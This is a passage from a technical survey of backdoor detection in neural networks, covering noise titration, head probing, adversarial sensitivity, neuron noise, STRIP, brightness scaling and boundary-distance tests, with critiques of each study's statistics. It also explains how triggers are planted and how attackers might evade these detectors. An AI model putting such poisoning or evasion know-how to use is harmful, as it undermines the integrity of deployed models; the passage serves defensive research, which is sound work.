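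A toy model suggests a possible mechanism, which the paper does not identify. In the model, one unit detects the patch and outputs max(0, a − 3), where a measures how well the input matches the patch. Any positive output raises the deer logit. For noise of strength σ, a has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The unit is active on 0.1% of noise images at σ = 1, 16% at σ = 3 and 38% at σ = 10, and its average output rises from 0.0004 to 0.25 to 2.7. Because the output is never negative, noise that resembles the patch can raise the deer logit, but noise that resembles the patch's negative can't lower it, so the effects don't cancel.

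Noise also activates units that detect antlers or wheels, so the network chooses the target class only if the patch detector influences the output more than those units do. That is plausible, because training has taught the network to choose the target class whenever the patch is present, whatever else the image contains. It also fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that some groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network were active only when the trigger was present.

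The titration score can also rise without any such attraction. In a linear classifier, the differences that noise causes between logits grow in proportion to σ, and softmax turns large differences into high confidence, so even a clean linear classifier would eventually score close to 100%. A suspect network's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with a clean network's score at the same σ, and the choice of σ and of the clean network is important.

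### A gradient map of the trigger

A defender who has the weights can also look for the trigger's location. Erichson and colleagues add noise to an image, compute the gradient of every logit at the noisy image, and keep the largest value for each pixel:

map(i, j) = largest value of ∂Z_k/∂x_ijc over all classes k and colours c

Here i and j give the pixel's position. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner, the pixels under the patch had large values. Cinà and colleagues found high weights in the same place in a linear classifier. They didn't need noise because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every input.

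The toy model suggests why a deep network needs the noise. On a clean image the patch detector is inactive, and a small change to the pixels leaves it inactive, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Noise strong enough to activate the detector makes it contribute to the gradient. Erichson and colleagues present the map as an illustration and do not use it to classify networks. The map should work best for a patch in a fixed position, since a warping trigger, for example, has no fixed set of pixels to highlight.

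### Results on 35 backdoored networks

The experiments covered three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Erichson and colleagues planted either a 3×3 patch or a watermark, usually by altering less than 5% of the training images. They computed the scores with pure noise. These are the results for the patch at γ = 0.95:

| Network and data | σ | Clean network | Backdoored networks | Number backdoored |
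|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% | 5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% | 5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% | 5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% | 2 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% | 3 |

Every backdoored network scored far above the clean one. The lowest score was 43.6%, for a PyramidNet with class 3 as the target. Two other PyramidNets with the same patch but different target classes scored 99.9%, so the strength of the signal may depend on which class the attacker picks. Raising γ to 0.99 reduced the clean ResNet's score from 18.9% to 0.6%, while all five backdoored ResNets still scored 89% or more.

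All 15 networks with the watermark had a titration score of 100%. In the ResNets, the watermark redirected only 82–85% of triggered images, compared with 96–100% for the patch, so a higher titration score does not mean a more successful attack. Each test took less than two seconds. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for a small trigger for every class, takes about 1.3 hours per network.

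The researchers also varied the intensity of the trigger, meaning the amount it adds to the pixel values, while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. When the trigger was too faint, the network did not learn it and the titration score stayed low. Above a certain intensity, the attack success rate rose steeply, and the titration score rose with it. The inequality pα² > λc²/G suggests such a threshold, because at a fixed poisoning rate p the network learns the trigger only if its strength α is large enough. The matching rise in the titration score shows that it responds to a working backdoor rather than to the presence of altered training images.

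Stronger triggers did not always give higher scores. In the LeNets with target class 3, the score was 65.9% at intensity 0.5, 96.6% at intensity 1 and 72.5% at intensity 2, although the trigger worked on more than 99% of images in all three. Under Flynn and colleagues' theory, a network trained on a very strong trigger needs to give it less weight and so should be less sensitive to noise that resembles it, which could explain the drop at intensity 2. But there was only one network at each intensity, so the drop could also be due to chance.

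### Weaknesses in the titration evidence

The table compares 35 backdoored networks with only five clean ones, one per row. Even if the researchers had fixed the alarm threshold in advance, zero false alarms in five tests would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. The five clean networks also differ in architecture or training data, so the table doesn't show how much the score varies between clean networks of the same kind.

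That variation can be large enough to cause false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that uses language models' weights, with its threshold set at the highest value among held-out clean models. Two new clean models, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6%. The original false positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe.

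Erichson and colleagues computed titration curves for a clean ResNet-18 at several stages of training. The score grew with σ early in training but became much less sensitive to noise later. They suggest using the curve to decide when to stop training, which is reasonable, but these results also show that a high score can come from an undertrained network rather than a backdoor. This weakens their remark that confident predictions on noise occur only in backdoored models.

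The choice of σ is also a problem. The researchers picked values, ranging from 4 to 100, at which the clean and backdoored curves were far apart. A defender with a single suspect network doesn't have both curves to compare. A clean network trained on similar data would provide the clean curve, but many defenders lack such a reference model. A fairer test would fix σ using one set of networks and measure the error rates on another.

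The triggers were also simple patches or watermarks, all used in all-to-one attacks, and the experiments did not include warping, sample-specific or clean-label attacks. The results contain a small error. One backdoored WideResNet scores 97.1% at γ = 0.95 and 99.1% at γ = 0.99, which is impossible for a single set of inputs because any prediction with confidence above 0.99 is also above 0.95. Both values are far above the clean network's, so the error doesn't affect the overall pattern.

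### Noise inside the network

Two later methods add noise to the network's internal values instead of the pixels, and count which classes the network then predicts. *ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) adds very strong Gaussian noise, with a variance of 10,000, after every layer. Each network had its own distribution of predictions, which hardly depended on the input. In backdoored networks, nearly all the predictions were the target class.

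Ren and Li summarise the distribution in a "benign score", which is close to 0 when one class dominates. Clean networks averaged between 0.305 and 0.576 on three datasets. Backdoored networks averaged at most 0.099 across five attacks, including two with sample-specific triggers. The method made no errors with a threshold chosen from the results.

The signal was weaker in small networks, so a small backdoored network could pass the test. Ren and Li planted the same kind of patch backdoor in four traffic-sign networks. The score fell from 0.253 with six convolutional layers to 0.066 with seven, 0.015 with eight and 0.003 with nine. They attribute the difference to spare capacity, which lets a large network devote much of its output space to the target class.

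Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, carried out a far larger test with a method called HTell. It skips most of the network and feeds random numbers directly into the head, the part that turns internal features into logits. The head is often a single linear layer, in which the logit of class k is

Z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the list of features and w_k and b_k are the weights and bias for that class. A trigger has to shift h in a way that makes the target logit the largest, whatever the image contains. Training can achieve this by increasing the target class's weights or its bias. HTell sends in many random feature lists, averages the probability of each class, and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

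The first-order analysis assumed noise with mean zero, so it doesn't rule out a linear head that favours one class on average. For most architectures, HTell draws each feature uniformly between 0 and 1, with a mean of ½. The average logit of class k is then b_k plus half the sum of its weights, so classes with larger weights tend to get higher logits. But these averages don't account for all of the method's success. A simpler detector that only compares the classes' average weights found 58% of the backdoors in a smaller version of the benchmark, with a false positive rate of 16%.

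On the main benchmark of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell identified the backdoor and its target class in 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged nine clean ones (2.11%). Each test took about 13 milliseconds. The full set of experiments covered 21 attacks and 14 architectures, so the objections about simple triggers and scarce clean networks apply much less to HTell than to the titration study.

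Yu and colleagues call HTell data-free because it uses no images, but it does use reference models. They used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of noise, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. Most of the attacks had a poisoning rate of 10%. In a separate test with patch triggers on ResNets of three sizes, HTell found all 48 backdoors at that rate and 43 of 48 at 1%. The results are strong evidence that random features lead to the target class, but weaker evidence for the titration score, which uses pixel noise and counts confident predictions of any class.

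### Sensitivity to adversarial perturbations

Random noise mostly wastes its effort, because few of its directions affect the prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an optimiser chooses in order to make the network wrong. Given an image x with the correct label y, it looks for the change r that maximises the loss on x + r, while no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, start from the hypothesis that such changes fool backdoored networks more easily than clean ones. They measure this with the sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, or SAP:

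SAP = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on perturbed images) / accuracy on clean images

A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% has an SAP of 0.7. Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy lets us compare networks whose clean accuracies differ.

The defender can't compute perturbations directly for the suspect network without its gradients, so they train a reference network on a small clean set, equal to 2% of the original training data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The defender then perturbs some of these images to fool the reference network, raising ε only until the reference network's SAP is nearly 1. Next, the defender runs the suspect network on the same images with and without the perturbations. If the suspect network's SAP exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.7, the defender concludes that it has a backdoor. This last step requires only predicted labels, and about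 100 perturbed images are enough.

Fares and Nandakumar tested the method on 50 clean networks per dataset and on 20 or 50 backdoored networks for each attack. The table gives the share of networks, clean and backdoored, that the method classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| Blended | 86.6% | 97.4% |
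| Warping | 100% | 100% |
| Visible sample-specific | 95.0% | 100% |
| Invisible sample-specific | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label, with hard-to-classify images | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Clean-label, with a sinusoidal pattern | 100% | 95.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the method did worst on the two simplest triggers, which is unusual for a detector. On GTSRB, it did worst on the two clean-label attacks. The architecture of the reference network made little difference in tests with two kinds of ResNet and a VGG, an older convolutional design. The researchers did not test vision transformers, which they acknowledge as a gap.

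To check the hypothesis, they compared two sets of neurons in each network: the 10,000 whose activity changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 whose activity changed most under an adversarial perturbation of the same image. The sets overlapped more in backdoored networks than in clean ones, which suggests that the optimiser finds and uses the pathway that the backdoor created. The overlap separated the two kinds of network more clearly for some architectures and attacks than for others.

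Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. For the visible sample-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, the method detected 90% of the backdoored networks with no false positives. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.862 for this test, but it should be at least 0.90, because 90% of the backdoored networks scored higher than every clean one. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is 6.8% in the patch and blended tests and zero in the other five, so either the threshold or the set of clean networks must have changed between tests. A real defender would have to use one threshold for all attacks.

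The poisoning rates were also high, between 5% and 50%. This much poisoning could make a network fragile for reasons that have little to do with the trigger. A network trained with the same number of random label errors would be a useful control. Backdoors may also be much harder to detect at lower poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues report that two other detectors, with published detection rates of 95% and 100% for patch backdoors at 5% poisoning, reached only 54% and 72% at 0.1%.

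An attacker who knows about the test could try to make the backdoored network robust to adversarial perturbations. When Fares and Nandakumar added this goal to the training loss, the attack success rate dropped substantially. Manoj and Blum's theorem on adversarial training predicts this conflict between robustness and the backdoor if the perturbations used in training include the trigger. It does not guarantee a conflict for other triggers, such as a patch that changes a few pixels by more than the training perturbations do.

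There is little later evidence on Attack To Defend. The closest is a result from Yu and colleagues for DF-TND, an older detector that also uses adversarial perturbations. DF-TND correctly identified 7.33% of the backdoored networks and flagged 9.05% of the clean ones, so it was useless on that benchmark. It perturbs inputs using the suspect network's own gradients and compares the classes, while Attack To Defend transfers perturbations from another network. DF-TND's failure shows that not every measure of adversarial sensitivity is a dependable sign of a backdoor, but it doesn't settle whether Attack To Defend works.

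### Adversarial noise on neurons

An optimiser can also change the network instead of the image. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that differ between neurons. They choose these numbers, within a fixed limit, to maximise the loss on clean images. In a clean network, the errors spread over many classes. In a backdoored network, the easiest way to cause errors is often to strengthen the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network assigns many of the misclassified images to the target class.

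This alone was unreliable, because repeated searches for the noise gave very different results. BAN therefore adds a second step, which separates the features the network needs for correct answers from the rest. Let h be the features that enter the last layer, and let m be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The method chooses m to minimise

L(m ⊙ h) − L((1 − m) ⊙ h) + λ|m|

where L is the loss for the correct labels. The first term makes the features kept by the mask sufficient for correct predictions. The second makes the remaining features bad at predicting the correct label, and the third keeps the mask small. BAN then runs clean images through the noisy network using only the remaining features. If the predictions pile up in one class, it reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

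Without the penalty on the mask, the optimiser can lower the total by keeping almost every feature, which leaves nothing to inspect. In one network with a patch backdoor, the mask's values summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192 without the penalty and 2,259 with it. BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that lacked the penalty, found 5 of 20 patch backdoors. It found 18 after Xu and colleagues added the penalty.

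BAN was tested on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, five attacks and 20 networks for each combination. It detected 290 of the 300 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, which gives the paper's average accuracy of 97.22%. Five of the ten networks it missed had blended triggers. With no false positives in 60 tests, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 5%, a much tighter bound than the titration study's results support. Testing a ResNet-18 took 56 seconds. BAN requires more access than a titration test because it needs the network's weights and a set of clean images equal to 1% of the training data.

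Recent work has examined BAN more than the other two methods, though mostly not as a detector. BAN can also repair a network by fine-tuning it under the neuron noise. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that this disabled the original trigger, but that other triggers still activated the backdoor most of the time. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including BAN, against a range of attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Two of the researchers had also worked on BAN. They found that a defence worked best when it looked for the kind of trace the attack had left. A network that passes BAN may therefore still contain a backdoor that another test would find.

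## Why predictions become stable once the trigger is present

Grosse and colleagues found that noise has an unusually weak effect on a backdoored network's predictions when the input carries the trigger. This is compatible with the unusually strong effect Erichson and colleagues found on ordinary inputs, where enough noise moves the prediction to the target class. The ordinary images started outside the target class's region of the input space, and strong noise moved them into it. The triggered images started well inside that region, and Grosse and colleagues used much weaker noise, which rarely moved them out.

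Suppose that on a clean picture of a frog, a network's "frog" logit is 2 higher than its "deer" logit, and that a trigger patch targeting "deer" adds 12 to the deer logit. With the patch, the deer logit is 10 higher. If weak noise shifts the difference between the two logits by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, it changes the clean prediction 16% of the time. Changing the patched prediction takes a shift of five standard deviations toward frog, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

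This calculation assumes that the trigger is still recognisable after the noise is added. That depends on the trigger and the kind of disturbance, so detectors based on this stability work on some triggers but not others.

### Counting labels around one image

Grosse and colleagues measure local smoothness by the entropy of the labels that the network gives to many noisy copies of an image:

W = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_c ln p_c)

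Here p_k is the share of copies that the network assigns to class k, and c is the number of classes. W stands for "wobbliness", and a low W means a smooth neighbourhood. If the network labels all 250 noisy copies of a patched frog image as "deer", W is 0. If it labels 150 noisy copies of a clean frog image as "frog", 75 as "bird" and 25 as "cat", the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and W is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten classes is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

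The result became stable at about 250 copies. Even if none of 250 copies changes label, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

Grosse and colleagues set out from an earlier hypothesis that pointed the other way. A patched frog differs from a clean one in only a few pixels, so it might sit close to the frog region, where a little noise would tip it back. They tested this in three settings:

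- The attacker poisons 15% of the training images and sends every class to one target.
- The attacker poisons 15% and sends each class to the next one.
- The attacker poisons only about 250 of more than 50,000 images.

W was much lower around images with a working trigger than around clean images, especially when the noise was weak. A pattern absent from the network's training data did not have this effect.

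Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks in the first setting, the average W of triggered images fell as the attack success rate rose, with a Pearson correlation of −0.77. In the second setting, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the correlation was −0.58 across 79 backdoor-class pairs. Averaging may explain some of this correlation. If W is 0.1 wherever the trigger works and 1.0 wherever it fails, a backdoor that works on half of the images has an average W of 0.55, and one that works on 90% has an average of 0.19, even though the successful images are equally stable in both networks.

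Grosse and colleagues tested how well W separates working triggers from other patterns. They compared W on a batch of clean images with W on a batch carrying a pattern, using a statistical test for a difference in variance. The AUROC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 in the first setting and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST in the third. Each figure comes from only 12 networks, three of them clean. The test also needs the trigger as an input, so these results confirm that the effect exists but do not show that a defender could use it to find an unknown backdoor.

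The researchers also stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% accuracy on clean images, to keep overfitting from affecting smoothness. The same architecture reached 91.8% with full training. A network with 60% accuracy probably classifies many clean images with low confidence, which would raise their W and exaggerate the contrast. Underfitting can't explain the whole effect, because the Fashion-MNIST networks showed it too and reached about 90% accuracy.

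### Stability without a backdoor

Stable predictions don't prove that a network has a backdoor, because patterns that were never trained as triggers can also make predictions stable. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse's search for small triggers on backdoored and clean networks, then added the resulting patterns to clean test images. Their stability test flagged every pattern, including those from clean networks, and each pattern sent 100% of a separate set of images to its target class.

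They also tried universal adversarial perturbations. Each is a single change, computed after training, that makes a network misclassify many images, though not necessarily as the same class. The results were inconclusive. On Fashion-MNIST the AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.05, which means the difference was large but in the wrong direction, with W varying less across clean images than across perturbed ones.

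The two experiments suggest that predictions become stable when there is strong evidence for one class, whatever the source of that evidence. An attacker can create such evidence by poisoning the training data, and an optimiser can find it in a network that nobody has tampered with. A filter that rejects an image because it carries a Neural Cleanse pattern has stopped an attack even if the network is clean, but a defender who used the same pattern to judge that network would wrongly conclude that it has a backdoor.

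### How accurately an attacker must reproduce the trigger

Random noise changes every pixel slightly. In practice, a trigger may change more, and more systematically, for example when someone holds a printed sticker at the wrong angle. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, altered the trigger before inserting it and measured how often the attack still worked. They used a face recogniser with 2,622 identities and a backdoor activated by a square pattern. With the original trigger, the attack succeeded 89% of the time.

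The attack's success rate generally fell as the change to the trigger grew. Moving the square or covering part of it lowered the rate most, and shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did. Covering the inner or upper-left part of the pattern reduced success more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Sharpening or blurring the trigger had almost no effect. A few changes increased the success rate, such as raising the contrast, making the square more opaque or moving it towards the centre of the picture.

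Changes to the trigger that were too small for a person to notice never reduced the attack's success rate below 50%. The network had therefore learned to respond to a family of similar patterns, as the stability under noise would suggest. When eight volunteers held printed copies of the trigger in front of a webcam, the attack succeeded about as often as with digital copies, although the network was usually less confident.

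A backdoor can also affect images without the trigger. In a second network, which estimated a person's age group, the attack success rate never fell below 40%, even when the researchers covered the trigger completely. The network was right only about 55% of the time before poisoning, and afterward nearly all its mistakes went to the target class. A network this inaccurate can assign an image to the target class without any trigger, so the success rate overstates the trigger's effect.

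### Overlaying other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned stability into a detector that checks each input as it arrives. The defender blends the image with 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs the network on every blend. If a truck overlays a clean frog, the result confuses the network. If the frog carries the deer patch, the patch usually remains visible enough for the network to choose "deer" every time. STRIP's score is the average entropy of the predictions:

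H = average over all blends of −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_c log₂ y_c)

where y_k is the probability that the network gives class k for one blend. A low H is suspicious. The defender measures H on clean images, fits a normal distribution, and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of clean images fall below it.

H is similar to W, but the two can differ. If the network labels half of the blends "frog" and half "ship", all with complete confidence, W is 0.69 nats because the labels vary, but H is 0 because no single prediction is uncertain. STRIP therefore depends on blends of clean images making the network unsure as well as changing its answer.

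In the original tests, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of two CIFAR-10 tests and one test on German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% for a square trigger on handwritten digits, although the paper's text gives a rate below 1% in every case. STRIP could still detect a large trigger, a cartoon cat spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. The entropy of images with this trigger was at most 0.0024, slightly below the minimum of 0.0035 for clean images. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and made each prediction take about 1.3 times as long.

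STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else the image shows. If a trigger works only on images of cats, overlaying a truck can stop it from working. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger with seven source classes and found that the entropies of triggered and clean images still differed. But a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold, and they concluded that STRIP appears to be ineffective against such attacks. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) later measured an AUROC of only 0.617 for a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10.

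STRIP has also had mixed results outside ordinary image classification. *IDEA* (2026) tested it on AI agents that operate a graphical interface. STRIP detected 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of the steps with any other kind of trigger.

### Scaled prediction consistency

Guo and colleagues disturb the image by making it brighter. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cut off anything above the maximum, and compute the scaled prediction consistency:

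SPC = share of brightened copies with the same predicted label as the original

If the network labels four of the five brightened copies of a patched frog image "deer", the SPC is 0.8. If it labels only one of the five brightened copies of a clean frog image "frog", the SPC is 0.2. The method needs only predicted labels and no clean images. Some classes are naturally more stable than others, so a defender who has clean images from every class can also adjust the score for the predicted class.

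The following AUROCs are for CIFAR-10. The last column replaces brightening with random noise of increasing strength.

| Attack | STRIP | SPC | Noise instead of brightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| Patch trained to survive movement | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| Clean-label, whole-image pattern | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.698 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.497 |
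| Invisible sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.421 |

All three tests detect patches, but only SPC reliably detects warping and sample-specific triggers, probably because brightening preserves the image's geometry, so warped edges stay in place until the picture turns white. Noise and overlays can hide such small distortions. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the features of faint whole-image triggers are less robust to noise.

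However, the noise column may understate how well noise can reveal backdoors. Some warping and sample-specific backdoors made the networks abnormally sensitive to noisy inputs. For their ablation study, in which they varied parts of the method, the researchers trained the backdoored networks to respond to noise as a clean network would. The noise variant was probably part of that study, in which case this training had already removed some of the behaviour the variant could have detected.

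A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which triggered images keep the target label when brightened. It models the network as a kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of similar training examples, and applies in the limit where there are as many poisoned images as clean ones. In the experiments, only 5–10% of the data was poisoned and large pixel values were capped, a step the theorem leaves out. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

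SPC fails when brightening doesn't separate the trigger from the rest of the image. Guo and colleagues report failures on simple tasks such as digits and traffic signs, where they suspect that the network fits clean images so closely that its predictions on them stay stable too. They also attacked their own method by training the network to classify brightened triggered images correctly. This cut the AUROC to 0.467 for a patch trigger, but small amounts of random noise then stopped the trigger from working.

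Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *IBD-PSC* that the limit on pixel values causes further errors. Pixels that are already black or white do not change, so a clean image made up mostly of such pixels keeps its label. A white patch can also disappear as its surroundings turn white. On speech, *STEP* (2026) found that SPC performed at chance level because audio models usually normalise every recording, which cancels any change in volume.

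Hou and colleagues therefore scale the network's parameters, which have no upper limit. They use batch normalisation layers, which standardise the network's internal values and then compute

output = γ × standardised value + β

where γ and β are learned. Starting from the last layers, they multiply γ and β by 1.5 in more and more layers and average the network's confidence in its original prediction. In backdoored networks, this confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for images with patch, warping or physical triggers. In a clean network, it fell at almost the same rate with and without the trigger. Their theorem, which assumes that the internal values follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, says that large enough values lead to the target class from any input. A triggered image is already there, so its label does not change. The method requires the weights, while SPC needs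 only labels.

Unequal class sizes weaken all of these detectors. In *RPP* (2026), the scores of STRIP, SPC and IBD-PSC against one attack were 98.5, 100 and 99.4 when the training classes were balanced. They fell to 18.6, 67.3 and 51.7 at an imbalance ratio of 200. Perhaps a network trained mostly on cats tends to predict "cat" whenever an image is unclear, which would make its predictions on clean cat images look as stable as those on triggered images.

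### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Another way to express stability is as a distance: how far can an input move before its label changes? Randomised smoothing, the technique from which Grosse and colleagues derived W, gives a guaranteed answer for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the vote cannot change within a radius of

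R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise strength and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a 60% majority gives a radius of 0.06 and a 99% majority gives 0.58. In practice p comes from a finite sample, so a real certificate uses a cautious lower estimate of it.

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) estimated such radii for 200 clean and 200 triggered images per trigger. They used a quick approximation, so the radii are not certified.

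| Images | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.015 | 0.308 |
| White square | 0.875 | 0.663 |
| Blended cartoon | 0.308 | 0.749 |
| Coloured watermark | 0.893 | 0.499 |
| Invisible pattern | 0.648 | 0.239 |

On CIFAR-10, every trigger moved images much further from the boundary. Several averages across the study are 0.893 with almost no spread. This looks like the largest value the procedure could return, so the real difference may be greater. In one exception, traffic signs with the invisible pattern were closer to the boundary than clean signs were.

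The detector, MDTD, estimates an input's distance to the class boundary by finding an adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that alters the label. It finds this change using the network's gradients, or by trial and error if the defender sees only labels. It then flags the input if its distance is far from the average for a few hundred clean images. The test assumes that clean distances follow a normal distribution.

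Rajabi and colleagues combined the detection rate and the share of clean images accepted into one score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With its iterative gradient method, MDTD beat STRIP in 24 of 30 tests, tied in three and lost in three. It did worst on flower photographs with a white square, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.48 for STRIP. The researchers attribute this to white flowers that resemble the trigger. Their claim that MDTD had the best score in almost all cases is too strong, because a detector based on image frequencies beat it on all six triggers for house numbers and on three of six for traffic signs. However, that detector needed the full training set and scored zero on the flowers.

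An attacker can also bring triggered images closer to the boundary by giving some of them their correct labels during training. Rajabi and colleagues' general conclusion, that this barely affects detection and makes the attack impractical, holds for most of their triggers but not for the white square. When half of the images with the square kept their correct labels, MDTD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.77 to 0.16, and the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

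### Exchanging parts of images

These tests all check for one kind of stability, so they can miss a trigger that lacks it. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) combine five measures and look for unusually high or low values. The defender needs only predicted labels and 30 clean images.

| Measure | Disturbance | What the defender counts |
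|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Paste the centre of the suspect image into clean images | Clean images that take the suspect's label |
| Weakness | The same | Clean images that keep their own label |
| Sensitivity | Paste the centre of clean images into the suspect image | Copies that keep the suspect's label |
| Inverse sensitivity | The same | Copies that take the clean image's label |
| Noise invariance | Add noise to the suspect image | Copies that keep the suspect's label |

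Suppose the suspect image is a frog with the deer patch in one corner. Pasting the centre of a truck picture over it hides the frog but not the patch, so the network still predicts "deer" and the sensitivity is high. If the frog has no patch, the network is likely to predict "truck". The right region size and noise strength depend on the trigger, so the defender tries 16 of each. An outlier detector for each measure learns the values of the 30 clean images, and a final detector combines the five results.

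The method relies on the trigger influencing the output more than ordinary features do, but the trigger does not have to work equally on every class. The method's AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.992 for 15 triggers, while STRIP's ranged from 0.402 to 0.967. For an all-to-all attack on digits, STRIP scored 0.457 and the new method 0.938. The target class in this attack depends on the original digit, so overlaying another digit, as STRIP does, can change the prediction even though the trigger still works.

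Warping triggers show why the detector has to check for noise invariance that is either lower or higher than that of clean images. On traffic signs, Fu and colleagues found that noise invariance fell steadily for clean images as the noise grew stronger, but for warped images it fell and then rose. Weak noise probably disrupts the warp, which lets the network recognise the original sign. Strong noise hides the sign as well, and the network may then return to predicting the target class for the same reason that its predictions shifted towards that class on Erichson and colleagues' noisy images. Adding the noise measure raised the AUROC for warping on CIFAR-10 from 0.508 to 0.924.

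The attacker had poisoned 15% of the training images in these tests, and the detector still made many errors on the hardest trigger. For warping on CIFAR-10, it caught 87% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones. It used a second set of 100 clean images to set the threshold. On a digit classifier without a backdoor, the detector rejected some clean digits, which reduced accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%.

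## How a backdoor changes the regions and boundaries between classes

Stability tests measure the area around one image. A backdoor can also change the size and shape of the whole region that a network assigns to each class. People sometimes describe the result as "blurred" boundaries.

### What "blurred" can mean

A backdoor might move a boundary closer to clean inputs, so that a smaller change to a picture of a frog makes the network predict "deer". It might also enlarge the region of input space that the network assigns to the target class. Or it could make the transition between two classes more gradual, with a wide zone where the network gives both classes similar probabilities.

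Researchers have measured how close the boundaries are and how much space the target class occupies, but there seems to be no direct measurement of softness, which would require measuring the network's confidence along a path across the boundary. With two classes, the confidence in one class is 90% when the margin (the difference between the two logits) is 2.2, and 10% when it is −2.2. If the margin changes by g per unit of distance, the transition is 4.4/g wide. A boundary can move towards the frogs without any change in g. A backdoor that makes the deer logit respond steeply to the trigger would make the transition sharper in the trigger's direction.

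*Confidence Matters* (2022) provides the closest evidence on whether a backdoor blurs the boundaries between classes. As the poisoning rate rose, average confidence stayed fairly stable on clean images and became much higher on poisoned ones. This shows no sign of blurring, but it describes the images themselves rather than the space between them. The local smoothness that Grosse and colleagues measured doesn't settle the question either, because it counts labels and ignores confidence. On present evidence, "moved" and "enlarged" describe the change better than "blurred".

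### Neural Cleanse and the shortcut hypothesis

The idea that a backdoor moves boundaries closer dates from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues argued that a trigger creates shortcuts from the regions of all other classes into that of the target class.

Manoj and Blum's two-point example shows how this can happen without affecting clean inputs. The classifier predicts "deer" when x₁ + wx₂ is positive. With w = 0, the clean cat at (−1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. If training on triggered cats raises w to 2, a move of 0.5 along x₂ is enough.

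Let δₖ be the size of the smallest single change that sends all inputs to class k, and let |T| be the size of a trigger for the target class t. The shortcut hypothesis is that

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δₖ for every other class k

If the trigger works on every input, the left-hand inequality is true by definition, because the trigger is a change that sends every input to t. The right-hand inequality is an empirical claim, and it fails if the trigger is large or if a clean class is easy to reach.

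To estimate δ for a class, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern u that minimise

L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u), k) + λ|m|

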